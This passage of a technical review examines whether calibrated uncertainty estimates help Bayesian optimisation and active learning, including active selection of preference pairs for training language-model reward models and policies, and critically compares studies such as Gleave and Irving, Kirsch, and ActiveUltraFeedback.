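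The clearest example is the Forrester function, which has one input, a local minimum near 0.2 and a much deeper one near 0.8. All three starting points missed the deep minimum. The ordinary surrogate's uncertainty intervals around it were so narrow that the search never went there. After 12 steps, recalibration showed that the intervals had been too narrow and widened them, and the search then found the deep minimum. The search reached an average value of −4.98 with recalibration and −0.99 without it (lower is better).

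The recalibrated search also found lower minima on average for the two-input Ackley function (6.0, against 12.4 without recalibration) and the ten-input Alpine function (12.5 against 15.5). Deshpande and Kuleshov report that, on seven further tasks, it did better on four, tied on two and did worse on one. When they tuned an image classifier for CIFAR-10, the recalibrated search reached a lower error in about half as many steps, but it did not improve results on SVHN.

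They support these results with a theorem that a calibrated model's estimate of the expected loss is correct on average over inputs drawn from the data distribution. A weather forecaster who announces the base rate every day is also correct on average. But choosing the next evaluation requires comparing particular inputs, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that those comparisons are right.

Foldager and colleagues replied to an earlier version of this work, arguing that Bayesian optimisation provides too few points to recalibrate reliably. Even for a perfectly calibrated model, the measured frequency at level *p* has variance $p(1-p)/N$ with *N* independent points. With ten points, the frequency at the 50% level has a standard deviation of 16 percentage points, so a recalibrator could easily make a well-calibrated model worse. The search also chooses points that are not independent, which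 probably aggravates the problem. When Foldager and colleagues tuned a small network on MNIST, recalibration increased the calibration error of Gaussian processes on a large test set from 0.019 to 0.041.

In *Calibrated Regression Against an Adversary Without Regret*, Deshpande, Marx and Kuleshov (2023) developed a method that doesn't need independent data. It divides the range of predicted probabilities into intervals, runs a separate correction for each, and updates the corrections after every observation. They prove that its forecasts become approximately calibrated even if an adversary chooses the data, and that its predictions end up at least nearly as good as the original model's. But both guarantees apply in the long run, and Bayesian optimisation is most useful when evaluations are few.

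Their method found lower average minima on all four functions in their main comparison, but only the gain on the six-hump camel function is large compared with its standard errors. The average minimum there fell from −0.38 to −1.03. On the ten-input Alpine function, it fell from 13.9 to 12.2, with standard errors of 1.8 and 1.6.

The experiments differ in several ways that could explain the disagreement.

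| | Foldager and colleagues | Deshpande and Kuleshov | Deshpande and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting points | 10 | Mostly 3 to 5 | 3 |
| Runs | 1,000 per surrogate | 5 per task | 5 per task |
| Recalibrator | Increasing curve | Usually a Gaussian process | Online correction for each interval |
| Surrogates | Four types | Gaussian process | Gaussian process |

The number of starting points probably matters most. When Deshpande and Kuleshov varied it on the Forrester function, recalibration did better in 80% of runs with three or four points, but in only 40% with seven or ten. Their result with ten points agrees with that of Foldager and colleagues, who also used ten. A Gaussian process fitted to three points may be very overconfident, and then even a crude correction helps. By the time the Forrester search widened its intervals, it also had about 15 points to recalibrate from, rather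 than three.

The surrogate's fit also matters. Recalibration helped most on the Forrester function with a linear surrogate, which can't represent the function's two dips. Without recalibration, the search with this surrogate made no measurable progress, so there was plenty of room to improve.

Chance may explain some of the remaining gains. With five runs, "80%" means four wins, and if two methods were equally good, a given one would win at least four runs about 19% of the time. Chance is unlikely to explain all of the gains, because their direction is consistent across tasks, but many of the individual results are weak.

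These comparisons also can't rule out that the gains come simply from wider intervals, which make the search explore more. More exploration helps whenever the search is stuck near a poor solution, even if the new intervals are inaccurate. On the Forrester function, a method that transforms the outputs before fitting the surrogate did better than recalibration and reached the true minimum of −6.02. Foldager and colleagues suggest that tuning the acquisition function's exploration parameter might work better when the only goal is a better balance between exploring and exploiting. Comparing recalibration with a search that uses a tuned exploration parameter and the same three starting points would show whether accurate intervals add any benefit.

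## Studies that measure how well uncertainty ranks examples

The trials and recalibration experiments mostly measured accuracy, calibration and labels saved, but not how well the uncertainty scores ranked examples. Few studies report both a ranking score and the labels saved, which are both needed to test directly whether ranking matters, ideally for the same model on the same task.

### A calibrated reward model that saved no labels

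Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, hoped to reduce the number of human comparisons needed to train a reward model. In each comparison, a person read two automatically written summaries and chose the better one. They trained on 92,858 comparisons of Reddit post summaries and tested on another 50,719. They also tested on 2,284 comparisons of news summaries, which were not in the training data.

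Each ensemble member started as a copy of the same 417-million-parameter pretrained language model. Gleave and Irving replaced each copy's final layer with a randomly initialized one and fine-tuned the whole network. For each member, they also randomly gave every comparison a weight of 0 or 2, with equal probability, and kept that weight throughout training. Each member therefore learned from a different set of about half the labels.

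In the active-learning test, the learner repeatedly drew 16 comparisons at random and received a label for the one with the best score, until it had 4,096 labels. Later passes through the data reused these labels in a new order. One selection rule chose the comparison with the least confident prediction, and another chose the one with the highest variance in the members' preference probabilities. A third rule, Thompson sampling, used a randomly chosen member as the sampled model. Over five seeds, no rule did significantly better than random selection on either Reddit posts or news.

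Poor calibration can't explain this result, because when Gleave and Irving grouped predictions by confidence, accuracy in each group was close to the predicted probability. Calibration also improved with larger models and more data.

The least-confident rule may have failed because it favoured noisy comparisons, where people often disagree about which summary is better. Even after training on every label, the 417-million-parameter model's choices matched people's only 62% of the time on Reddit posts, compared with 50% for guessing, so active learning had little room to show a benefit.

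### The oracle test

The ensemble's variance did no better, even though it should have avoided the problem of noise. This might be because the estimate was poor, the rule used it badly, or the comparisons were all about equally useful. To test the estimate on its own, Gleave and Irving built a dataset in which they knew the noise exactly.

1. They trained an "oracle" reward model on the full set of human labels.
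2. They drew new labels at random from the oracle's predicted probabilities.
3. They trained an ensemble on a subset of the comparisons with these new labels.
4. For each test comparison, they measured the KL divergence between the ensemble's probabilities and the oracle's, and checked whether it was larger where the ensemble members disagreed more.

The oracle makes it possible to separate ignorance from noise. If the oracle and the ensemble both give one summary a 60% chance of winning, the ensemble will still predict the wrong winner 40% of the time. But it has nothing left to learn about that comparison, and its measured error is zero.

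The highest Spearman correlation between ensemble disagreement and error was 0.36, with 42 members. With three members in the same setting, it was 0.25. Larger models did slightly better, and varying the training data between members made no significant difference. Gleave and Irving conclude that poor uncertainty estimates largely explain why active learning failed.

Even a perfect estimator can have a correlation as low as 0.36. Suppose the model's errors have a standard deviation of 1 on half of the comparisons and 2 on the other half, and the estimator gives the correct standard deviation for each comparison. Any single error may happen to be small, so when we take one comparison from each half, the more uncertain one has the larger error only 70% of the time. The Spearman correlation between uncertainty and error size is then 0.35. The highest possible correlation for the summaries depends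 on how much the model's true epistemic uncertainty varied between them, which nobody measured.

A weak correlation can also be useful when the learner picks one candidate out of 16. If uncertainty and error were jointly normal with a Spearman correlation of 0.36, the most uncertain candidate would have an above-average error about three times in four. If labels for high-error comparisons were especially valuable, choosing by uncertainty should have produced some gain. Perhaps the ranking was worse during active learning, when the ensemble had seen few labels, or perhaps a comparison's error was a poor guide to the value of its label.

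Gleave and Irving's suggestion that thousands of members might produce good enough estimates seems optimistic. A variance calculated from three members has a typical error as large as the variance itself, while with 42 members the typical error is about 22%. If this sampling noise accounts for the whole rise from 0.25 to 0.36, an infinite ensemble would reach only about 0.37, by a rough calculation.

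### Ensembles that share a pretrained model

Gleave and Irving's explanation is that the members were too similar. Fine-tuning works with few labels because the model stays close to its pretrained starting point, but members that all stay close to the same point tend to agree. If the pretrained model misclassifies sarcastic text, for example, every member may make the same mistake. They suggest training several smaller pretrained models instead of one large one.

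This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by comparing their ensemble with one built from separately pretrained models. Low diversity alone doesn't make a ranking worse, since halving the disagreement on every comparison would preserve the order. The ranking gets worse only if disagreement shrinks most where the members make the same mistake, as in the sarcasm example.

Later work with BERT by Osband, Irving and colleagues shows that ensembles can reduce the number of labels needed even when every member starts from the same pretrained model. Their experiment differed from the summary experiment in several ways.

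| | Summary comparisons | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Predict which summary a person prefers | Classify sentences and pairs of sentences |
| Label noise | High, and varies between comparisons | Low on MNLI, the largest task |
| Parameters | 417 million | Just over 100 million |
| Selection | Best 1 of 16 | Best 4 of 40 |
| After the first pass | Reuse all chosen labels in a new order | Keep selecting, including from labelled examples |
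| Measure of success | Accuracy as labels accumulate | Labels needed to match training on the full dataset |

Label noise is a better explanation for the different results than the number of candidates. When labels are close to random, the model learns little from even a well-chosen one. The number of candidates probably isn't the reason, because choosing 1 of 16 is slightly more selective than choosing 4 of 40. Repeatedly selecting examples that already had labels could also matter.

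The failure with summaries is strong evidence that good predictive calibration isn't enough to make active learning work, but much weaker evidence that poor ranking was the cause. Gleave and Irving had only one active-learning result, in which no rule helped, so they couldn't check whether better rankings went with larger gains. They also note that a similar variance rule had helped in about three-quarters of the simulated robotics and Atari tasks in earlier research.

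*Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP* (2026) also found that an uncertainty estimate can do well on one test and fail at selection, in this case for emotion labelling, another task where people disagree. The paper estimated uncertainty by sampling several sets of network weights. Across 23 emotion categories, the Spearman correlation between estimated aleatoric uncertainty and annotator disagreement was 0.49 to 0.56 on validation data and 0.34 to 0.42 on test data. But selection by BALD collapsed, while entropy and random selection remained stable. The correlation was for noise averaged over whole categories, so it didn't measure how well BALD ranked individual texts.

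### Shrinking disagreement in larger models

If larger models disagree less, the size of their epistemic uncertainty estimates may be wrong even when the estimates rank examples correctly. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, calls this drop in disagreement "epistemic uncertainty collapse". If we train many networks, divide them into groups and average the predictions within each group, the averages approach the same prediction as the groups grow, so the disagreement between groups goes to zero. Kirsch suggests that larger models disagree less because a wide network works like one of these groups, averaging over many internal parts that could each have made a prediction.

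In the simplest case, this would leave the ranking intact. If single networks' predictions on input *x* have variance $\sigma^2(x)$, then averages over groups of *M* independent networks have variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2(x)}{M}.$$

Every input's variance shrinks by the same factor, so a learner that selects by variance would still choose the same examples. BatchBALD would be at greater risk because understated disagreement can make it choose duplicates.

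Kirsch tested explicit groups by training 24 image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and dividing them in several ways, from 24 groups of one to two groups of twelve. He measured how well disagreement between groups distinguished CIFAR-10 photographs from photographs of house numbers. The AUROC fell slowly as the groups grew, which he attributes to the collapse. But larger groups also meant fewer groups, which made the variance estimates noisier. A variance estimated from 24 groups has a typical error of about 29%, compared with 141% for two groups. This noise could have damaged the ranking even if the true variances had all shrunk equally. Increasing the size of the groups while keeping their number fixed would show which explanation is right.

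His experiments on wider networks avoid this problem because every ensemble had ten members. He trained the ensembles on MNIST digits and calculated their average BALD scores on ordinary digits, on a set that included ambiguous digits, and on images of clothing.

| Relative width | BALD, ordinary digits | BALD, ambiguous digits | BALD, clothing | AUROC, digits against clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
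| 1 | 0.040 | 0.183 | 0.228 | 0.824 |
| 8 | 0.018 | 0.125 | 0.162 | 0.842 |
| 32 | 0.011 | 0.084 | 0.110 | 0.847 |
| 128 | 0.010 | 0.081 | 0.110 | 0.848 |

From the narrowest to the widest networks, the average score fell by a factor of 4.2 on ordinary digits but only 2.1 on clothing. This made the unfamiliar clothing images stand out slightly more, so the AUROC, which measures one kind of ranking, rose even as the scores shrank.

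That ranking isn't necessarily the right one for choosing images to label. The average score for the ambiguous set was 4.6 times the score for ordinary digits in the narrowest networks and 8.4 times in the widest. A wide network might therefore select more ambiguous images, such as a digit that could be a 4 or a 9, even though their labels teach it little and it is better at recognising clothing. This is uncertain because group averages don't show how the ranks of individual images changed, and Kirsch ran no active learning. He also notes that *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole* found a significant decline in the detection of unfamiliar images when similar networks were trained on CIFAR-10.

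Some of the lost disagreement may be recoverable. Kirsch extracted ten smaller networks from a single wide one by learning which weights each should keep, and their disagreement was close to that of an ordinary ensemble. He also took pretrained image classifiers, which normally average their predictions for different parts of an image, and kept those predictions separate. For ResNet models, the disagreement between these predictions was better than the original model's entropy at picking out images the model classified accurately, but the calibration error was worse. The results varied between models and measures.

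Disagreement also shrinks as language models grow, but slowly. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) reports that it falls roughly in proportion to $N^{-\gamma}$, where *N* is the number of parameters and $\gamma$ is between about 0.08 and 0.20. A tenfold increase in parameters therefore reduces disagreement by about 17% to 37%. The part of the reducible loss that doesn't show up as disagreement falls faster, so disagreement may account for a larger share of the reducible loss in larger models, even as it shrinks. But this is a trend in average disagreement, and it doesn't show whether larger models rank the examples in the same order.

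### Correlations between predictions

Active learning may depend less on ranking individual examples than on knowing how they are related. Wang, Sun and Grosse (2020), in *Beyond Marginal Uncertainty*, tested this idea with small regression models. They assumed that the learner knew which inputs it would face later, and selected labels with a rule like EPIG. For normally distributed predictions, the information that one label provides about one target is

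$$-\tfrac12\log(1-r^2), \qquad r = \rho\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\sigma_n^2}},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the function's values at the candidate and the target, $\sigma$ is the epistemic standard deviation at the candidate and $\sigma_n$ is the standard deviation of the noise. When noise is negligible, only the correlation matters, so a model could get the scale of its uncertainty completely wrong and still select the right example.

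The scale of the estimated standard deviations matters again when noise is substantial. Suppose $\sigma_n = 0.1$, and one candidate has $\rho = 0.9$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, while another has $\rho = 0.6$ and $\sigma = 1$. Their values of *r* are 0.64 and 0.60, so the learner chooses the first. If the estimator halves both values of $\sigma$, the values of *r* become 0.40 and 0.59, and the learner chooses the second.

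Wang and colleagues separated selection from prediction more cleanly than most active-learning trials do. Different models chose which examples to label, but the same model then learned from those labels and made the test predictions. They knew the exact posterior for the synthetic data, so they could compare each model's estimated correlations with the true ones. After one round of selection, models with more accurate estimates had chosen better examples. Across models and settings, the accuracy of the estimates and the quality of the chosen examples had a correlation of 0.76.

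When the same researchers selected labels by BALD instead, performance appeared unrelated to the quality of the estimated variances. But better variance estimates can't stop BALD from choosing points that are irrelevant to the test inputs. The contrast is strong evidence for combining accurate correlations with a rule that uses them. It doesn't show that ranking is unimportant, because accurate correlations helped by letting the learner rank candidates by their value for the test inputs.

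Wang and colleagues also tested eight real datasets, where there was no exact posterior for comparison. They gave every model the same means and variances and scored how well its correlations predicted batches of five related outcomes. Dropout had the worst average rank of seven methods, at 4.7 on a scale from 0 (best) to 6, even though its individual predictions scored well. Deep ensembles averaged 1.9, close to the best. Ensembles also generally chose better examples to label than dropout did, including when another model made the final predictions. The study did not include epinets or Laplace approximations.

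### Joint scores on synthetic problems

*The Neural Testbed* compared a wider range of estimators on synthetic classification problems with two-dimensional inputs. Its scores measure the KL divergence from the true probabilities, so lower is better. Langevin sampling, in the table, is very slow but approaches exact Bayesian inference with enough computing power.

| Estimator | ECE | Error on single labels | Error on ten labels together |
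|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.078 | 0.129 | 1.367 |
| Dropout | 0.080 | 0.128 | 1.347 |
| Ensemble | 0.079 | 0.128 | 1.356 |
| Ensemble with prior networks | 0.085 | 0.129 | 1.015 |
| Langevin sampling | 0.082 | 0.122 | 0.947 |

Adding fixed prior networks to the ensemble reduced its joint error by a quarter, but its single-label error hardly changed and its ECE was slightly worse. Anyone choosing an estimator by calibration would have missed the improvement. Osband and colleagues later found that an epinet also made better joint predictions than the other methods, with less computation.

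The researchers then used these estimators for Thompson sampling, in problems with 1,000 possible actions. They left out Langevin sampling because it would have taken too long. After 50,000 steps, estimators with better joint predictions had lost much less reward. Single-label error had no significant correlation with reward lost, but it ranged only from 0.128 to 0.130, leaving almost no variation that could have explained the results. Joint predictions therefore matter among estimators with equally good single-label predictions, but the result might differ on a task where single-label predictions varied more in quality.

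Thompson sampling is also a different task from choosing which examples to label. In the table, the ordinary ensemble and dropout barely beat a single network at joint prediction, yet both reduced the number of labels BERT needed. On the closely related synthetic active-learning problem, the ensemble learned faster than dropout, although dropout had a very slightly better joint score in the table. The epinet did best in both kinds of test, which fits the hypothesis, but agreement for one estimator is weak evidence.

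Results for Laplace approximations fit less well. In *Promises and Pitfalls of the Linearized Laplace in Bayesian Optimization*, Kristiadi, Immer and colleagues (2023) ran preliminary tests on seven of the testbed's problems. On a scale where uniform guessing scores 1, the two Laplace versions had errors of 0.57 and 0.64, compared with 0.39 for a single network and 0.38 for an ensemble. All four made correct predictions about 92% of the time. In the same paper, Laplace approximations matched or beat a standard Gaussian process at Bayesian optimisation, but Kristiadi and colleagues attribute this to the underlying networks' accurate predictions. The poor testbed scores may reflect underconfidence rather than bad correlations, because a single network scored better despite having no epistemic uncertainty.

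A more demanding test is whether a model's joint predictions can be used to update it on new labels. Kirsch et al. (2022) tested this on MNIST by sampling 10,000 dropout masks, giving more weight to the masks that had predicted five new labels well, and comparing the result with retraining on those labels. For labels chosen to be informative, reweighting reduced accuracy by 5.7 percentage points on average, while retraining raised it by 2.0 points. For random labels, reweighting made no difference and retraining added 1.8 points.

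Dropout's joint predictions were therefore least reliable on the labels that mattered most for learning. But *BatchBALD* used them on MNIST too, and they were good enough to avoid duplicates and reduce the number of labels needed. Recognising that two images are near-copies is much easier than predicting how a label will change every other prediction, so an estimator with a poor joint score may still choose a good batch.

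### The missing comparison in large models

Recent research often measures one side of the relationship without the other. *Active learning for photonic crystals* (2026) explicitly states the ranking hypothesis, that uncertainty need only rank examples by their true error. The Spearman correlation between uncertainty and squared error stayed positive throughout active learning and was similar for a deep ensemble and a single network with a Bayesian last layer. Because the two correlations were similar, the comparison can't show what happens when ranking gets better or worse, and the models were not large. The argument also depends on the assumption that the examples with the largest errors are the most valuable to label, which may be reasonable for low-noise simulations but is doubtful for human preferences.

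For reward models, *RewardUQ* compared accuracy and calibration without running active learning. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) used uncertainty to choose preference data, with an ensemble of heads on a frozen language model, but left to future work how the backbone and ensemble size affect the quality of the selection. Varying the number of heads would be a useful experiment because it should change how noisy the ranking is without changing the model's average predictions much.

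A convincing study would run several estimators on the same large model and task, and report each one's calibration, ranking quality, joint scores and number of labels saved. It would also train the same model on the labels each estimator chose, as Wang and colleagues did. Adding a single label to a large model's training data usually affects the model less than changing the random seed does. To measure how well uncertainty ranks examples by label value, researchers could therefore divide the candidates into ten groups by uncertainty score, train on the same number of labels from each group, and check whether the higher-scoring groups improve the model more.

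## Active selection of preference data for large language models

To teach a language model people's preferences, developers collect several responses to a prompt and ask a judge, either a person or another model, which of two is better. Some developers fit a reward model to the judge's choices and then train the language model, called the policy, to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Others train the policy directly on the choices, as in DPO. In either case, active selection means choosing which pairs the judge compares. Sixteen responses to a prompt form 120 possible pairs, and the judge usually compares only one of them.

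Three studies from 2026 disagree about whether this selection helps. Asghari and colleagues report that it reduced the number of labels needed by more than a factor of ten. *ActiveUltraFeedback* found that training on the most uncertain pairs produced a worse policy than training on random pairs. *Random Is Hard to Beat*, by Oh, Lee and colleagues, found no consistent benefit from active selection.

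### Earlier studies

Gleave and Irving's ensemble had saved no labels on human comparisons of summaries. Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, tried again with human judgements of the same kind. They blamed the earlier failure partly on biased uncertainty estimates and partly on redundancy, since scoring comparisons one at a time can fill a batch with similar ones. Their rule adds a bonus for unusual prompts to the BALD score of each comparison:

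$$\mathrm{BALD}(x, y_1, y_2) + \beta\left[\log D(x) - \frac{\psi(n(x)+1)}{d}\right].$$

Here $D(x)$ measures how far the prompt's embedding is from its neighbours in the pool, $n(x)$ counts the prompts already selected nearby, $d$ is the number of dimensions, and $\psi$ is the digamma function, which rises roughly like a logarithm. The rule therefore favours prompts in sparse regions, but less so once the learner has selected similar ones. The BALD scores came from an ensemble of small networks on a frozen language model.

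This rule needed 33% fewer labels than random selection on Reddit posts and 68% fewer on news articles. It also beat the randomised rules of Kirsch and colleagues. Redundancy only partly explains Gleave and Irving's result, though, because their learner picked each comparison from a fresh random set of 16, which should have kept out most near-copies. Like an upper confidence bound, the rule also depends on the scale of the uncertainty unless the developer retunes $\beta$.

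In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024), the learner formed its own pairs by choosing two of the 100 responses that the small language model Gemini Nano generated for each prompt. A reward model built on the larger Gemini Pro simulated the human judge. Its choices were noisy, so when given the same pair twice, it chose the same response only 62% of the time on average, as would happen if one response had a 74% chance of being chosen each time.

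The learner's reward model was an ensemble of ten small heads, and Gemini Nano stayed unchanged throughout. To measure progress, the researchers had the model generate 100 new responses, took the one with the highest predicted reward, and recorded how often the simulated judge preferred it to an ordinary response.

The best rule was double Thompson sampling, which draws two heads at random and pairs the response each scores highest. It needed about a tenth of the labels to match the performance of random pairs with 30,000. Another rule, infomax, picks the pair whose preference probability varies most between heads. It did very well at first but later fell far behind, even though it used the same kind of ensemble. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that infomax keeps selecting responses that earlier labels have shown to be poor.

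They also compared the ensemble with an ordinary reward model after training each on 40,000 labels. As in *The Neural Testbed*, the two did about equally well on single predictions, but the ensemble was much better at joint ones. However, they also used the joint score to choose learning rates. Double Thompson sampling beat the best rule that didn't use uncertainty, but it also chose pairs differently, so the ensemble may not account for all of the improvement.

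*Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) instead used a last-layer Laplace approximation, which covered the roughly 512 weights in the reward model's head. The reward model was built from Pythia-70M, a small language model with 70 million parameters. For each comparison, they chose one response by Thompson sampling and the other by a rule that favored both strong responses and responses whose chance of winning was most uncertain.

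With 1,400 labels from an AI judge, the reward model's accuracy averaged between 57.7% and 59.7% over three runs, depending on the mix, compared with 56.1% for random pairs. With 3,500 labels it ranged from 58.7% to 63.5%, but accuracy with random pairs fell to 54.9%. That drop suggests the larger test may be noisy, since it used a single run of each method. Favouring strong rivals worked best in the larger test, while the two extremes of the mix did about equally well in the smaller one. Cercola and colleagues call their uncertainty estimates calibrated but didn't measure calibration.

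### A tenfold saving with online training

Asghari and colleagues scaled up the approach of Dwaracherla and colleagues and also trained the policy, a 9-billion-parameter version of the open-weight language model Gemma. The policy generated 16 responses to each prompt, and the learner chose the pair whose preference probability varied most across 100 small heads with fixed prior networks. This is the infomax rule, which had performed worse than double Thompson sampling in 2024. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human feedback simulated the judge.

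The main result is that this system matched a conventional one trained on 200,000 labels while using fewer than 20,000. But the two systems differed in much more than how they chose pairs. The paper compares four systems:

| System | When the policy that writes the responses changes | Pair the judge sees |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | Never | Random |
| Periodic | After every 25,600 labels | Random |
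| Online | After every 64 labels | Random pair from 16 responses |
| Information-directed | After every 64 labels | Most uncertain pair from 16 responses |

The tenfold figure compares the information-directed system with the offline one, so it includes the benefit of online training. An online learner collects labels on responses from its current policy, whereas the offline system collected all its labels on the original policy's responses before training the policy. The online systems also add a small positive constant, called an "affirmative nudge", to every training signal. Without it, performance collapsed after some number of batches.

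Only the comparison between the online and information-directed systems can show what uncertainty contributed. The researchers found a further large improvement from the online system to the information-directed one, but they don't state how many labels it saved. The information-directed system also replaced the reward model's linear head with a larger network. That change probably doesn't explain its better performance, because it didn't improve the other systems.

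The improvement may not have required estimates of epistemic uncertainty. The paper illustrates the rule with a prompt asking whether a comment is positive or negative. The least uncertain pair of responses was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most uncertain was "positive" and "Neutral." A judge's choice between the first two would give the reward model almost no information. Random pairs from a single policy may often be equivalent in this way, so any rule that avoids such pairs should help.

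The researchers produced this example with the heads' initial random weights, before the heads had learned from any labels. At that stage, disagreement mostly measures how different two responses are. For a linear head whose weights $\theta$ are independent with variance 1, the variance of the difference in reward is exactly the squared distance between the two embeddings:

$$\mathrm{Var}\bigl[\theta^\top (z - z')\bigr] = \lVert z - z' \rVert^2.$$

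As labels accumulate, the heads disagree less about familiar kinds of differences between responses, an effect that embedding distance alone can't capture. A useful control would be an online learner that always requests a label for the two responses whose embeddings are furthest apart. If it did nearly as well as selection by disagreement, most of the gain would come from the variety of the responses.

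The paper's most striking claim, a 1,000-fold saving at a million labels, is an extrapolation. Asghari and colleagues fitted the curve

$$w(n) = 1 - \tfrac12\,(n/a)^{-b}$$

to each system's win rate $w$ after $n$ labels, where the win rate is how often the judge prefers the trained policy's response to the original policy's. They then calculated that the offline system would need a billion labels to match the other's performance at a million. A billion is 5,000 times the number of prompts in their training set, and each prompt supplied one label.

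Under this formula, the saving grows as a power of $n$. For it to grow from tenfold at 20,000 labels to 1,000-fold at a million, the information-directed system's exponent $b$ must be about 2.2 times the offline system's. If the true ratio were 1.8, the saving at a million labels would be about 230-fold. The formula assumes that both win rates keep rising towards 100%, so it ignores any limit set by the model's size.

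The paper doesn't report the ensemble's calibration or any measure of how well the heads' disagreement ranked pairs. Its results show that a learner can save many labels using an ensemble whose calibration is unchecked, but not whether a better-calibrated ensemble would have saved more.

### When the most uncertain pairs make poor training data

*ActiveUltraFeedback* is closer to a controlled test of selection rules, because it used the same kind of ensemble for every active rule. Thirty language models, ranging from 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters, each wrote one response to each of about 60,000 prompts. An ensemble of 20 heads on a frozen reward model estimated each response's reward $r$ and uncertainty $u$. A selection rule then chose two of the 30 responses to each prompt, and a large language model scored both from 1 to 5 to decide which was better.

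The researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on each finished dataset with DPO and measured its average gain on four benchmarks of mathematics, instruction-following, truthfulness and general response quality. They also trained a new reward model on each dataset and tested it on RewardBench 2, a set of comparisons with known answers. They treated differences of at least 0.008 on the benchmark average and 0.02 on RewardBench 2 as significant.

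The active rules work as follows:

- InfoMax picks the pair with the widest interval for the preference probability.
- Double Thompson sampling draws a random reward for each response from within its interval and picks the highest, then draws again for the other response.
- MaxMinLCB looks for a response that is likely to beat all the others and pairs it with its strongest rival.
- DRTS, short for double reversed Thompson sampling, pairs the response with the highest random draw with the one that has the lowest.
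- DeltaUCB picks the pair with the largest plausible difference in quality.

The table gives the gains over the original model, along with the average scores of the responses the judge preferred and rejected.

| Rule | Benchmark average | RewardBench 2 | Preferred score | Rejected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.046 | 0.278 | 4.52 | 3.56 |
| InfoMax | 0.016 | 0.297 | 3.67 | 3.16 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 0.023 | 0.224 | 4.86 | 4.58 |
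| MaxMinLCB | 0.016 | 0.230 | 4.86 | 4.68 |
| DRTS | 0.127 | 0.312 | 4.75 | 1.97 |
| DeltaUCB | 0.120 | 0.339 | 4.71 | 2.11 |

InfoMax was significantly worse than random selection for fine-tuning. On RewardBench 2, it scored 0.019 higher than random selection, a difference just short of significant. DeltaUCB was significantly better than random selection in both comparisons.

InfoMax favored responses from weak models because the ensemble was more uncertain about their quality. The researchers explain that large recent models nearly always write good responses, while small older models sometimes do well and often fail. The ensemble may have ranked the responses correctly by uncertainty, but those that won InfoMax's comparisons scored 3.67 on average, barely better than those that lost random comparisons. Learning which of two mediocre responses is better does little to teach a policy to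 write good ones.

The shape of the InfoMax score adds to the problem. For a pair with a predicted difference in reward of $\Delta$ and a combined uncertainty of $s = u + u'$, the two scores are

$$\text{InfoMax: } \sigma(\Delta + \beta s) - \sigma(\Delta - \beta s), \qquad \text{DeltaUCB: } \sigma(\Delta + \beta s).$$

Suppose $\beta = 1$ and consider two pairs of responses. One pair contains a strong response and a weak one, and the other contains two unpredictable responses of similar quality.

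| Pair | $\Delta$ | $s$ | InfoMax | DeltaUCB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong against weak | 3 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Two unpredictable responses | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.63 | 0.85 |

InfoMax strongly prefers the unpredictable pair, partly because its uncertainty is greater. The curve $\sigma$ is also steepest where the responses are evenly matched, so even with $s = 1$ for both pairs, a tie would score 0.46 and a difference of 3 only 0.10.

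This version of InfoMax also ignores correlation between each head's errors on the two responses. For example, the heads may disagree about how good two near-identical responses are, while each head gives both responses the same reward. With $u = 1$ for each response, the interval runs from 12% to 88%, although every head gives exactly 50%. Asghari and colleagues' rule would assign this pair zero variance and skip it. The version of double Thompson sampling here has the same weakness because it draws each response's reward separately, whereas Dwaracherla and colleagues drew a whole head. Both rules may therefore have performed poorly partly because they discard the ensemble's joint predictions.

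DeltaUCB's success is weaker evidence for the value of using uncertainty than it seems, because its score also rises with the predicted difference in quality. The researchers tried $\beta = 1$ and $\beta = 2$ but not $\beta = 0$, which would ignore uncertainty and select the largest predicted difference. Another comparison suggests that this might do well. A rule that had the judge score all 30 responses and then paired the best with the worst gained 0.111 on the benchmarks and 0.318 on RewardBench 2 without estimating uncertainty.

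A pair's value for fine-tuning may not depend on its label. One baseline always paired a response from a 32-billion-parameter model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model in the same family and assumed, without using a judge, that the larger model's was better. It had the highest benchmark gain, 0.137, but gained only 0.100 on RewardBench 2, far below random selection. A reward model learns little from a label that is easy to predict, but the pair can still clearly show a policy what to imitate and what to avoid. BALD and InfoMax estimate how much the label will reveal, so they can miss this value.

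DeltaUCB's exact gains are also uncertain. Over five random seeds, its average gain was 0.101 on the benchmarks and 0.282 on RewardBench 2, almost the same as the 0.278 that a single run with random pairs gained on RewardBench 2. The researchers had tuned DeltaUCB separately for fine-tuning and for reward models, so different settings might explain the drop from the main comparison. On three other collections of prompts, DeltaUCB beat random selection on RewardBench 2 by 0.023 to 0.039. A modest advantage for reward models therefore seems likely, though probably smaller than the 0.061 in the main comparison.

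The advantage for fine-tuning is better supported, although one benchmark inflates it. AlpacaEval 2, which measures general response quality, accounts for more than half of DeltaUCB's average gain. Without it, the ranking of the three methods is unchanged, with average gains of 0.067 for DeltaUCB, 0.036 for random pairs and 0.016 for InfoMax.

### A negative result for entropy and reward margins

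Oh and colleagues tested active selection with online DPO, where the policy writes the responses and trains directly on an AI judge's choices. They used four language models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, several judges, and prompts about harmlessness, helpfulness and following instructions. They ran each combination with three seeds.

Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations, including all six that used judges from the GPT-5 family. With GPT-5 as judge and Qwen2.5-7B as the policy, for example, the win rate against the original model was 54.7% with random selection and 49.0% with active selection. Active selection also made each round of labelling and training about 20 times slower, at 181 seconds instead of 9. The extra three minutes of computing could be worthwhile if they saved several human judgements, but they are hard to justify when a model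 supplies the labels.

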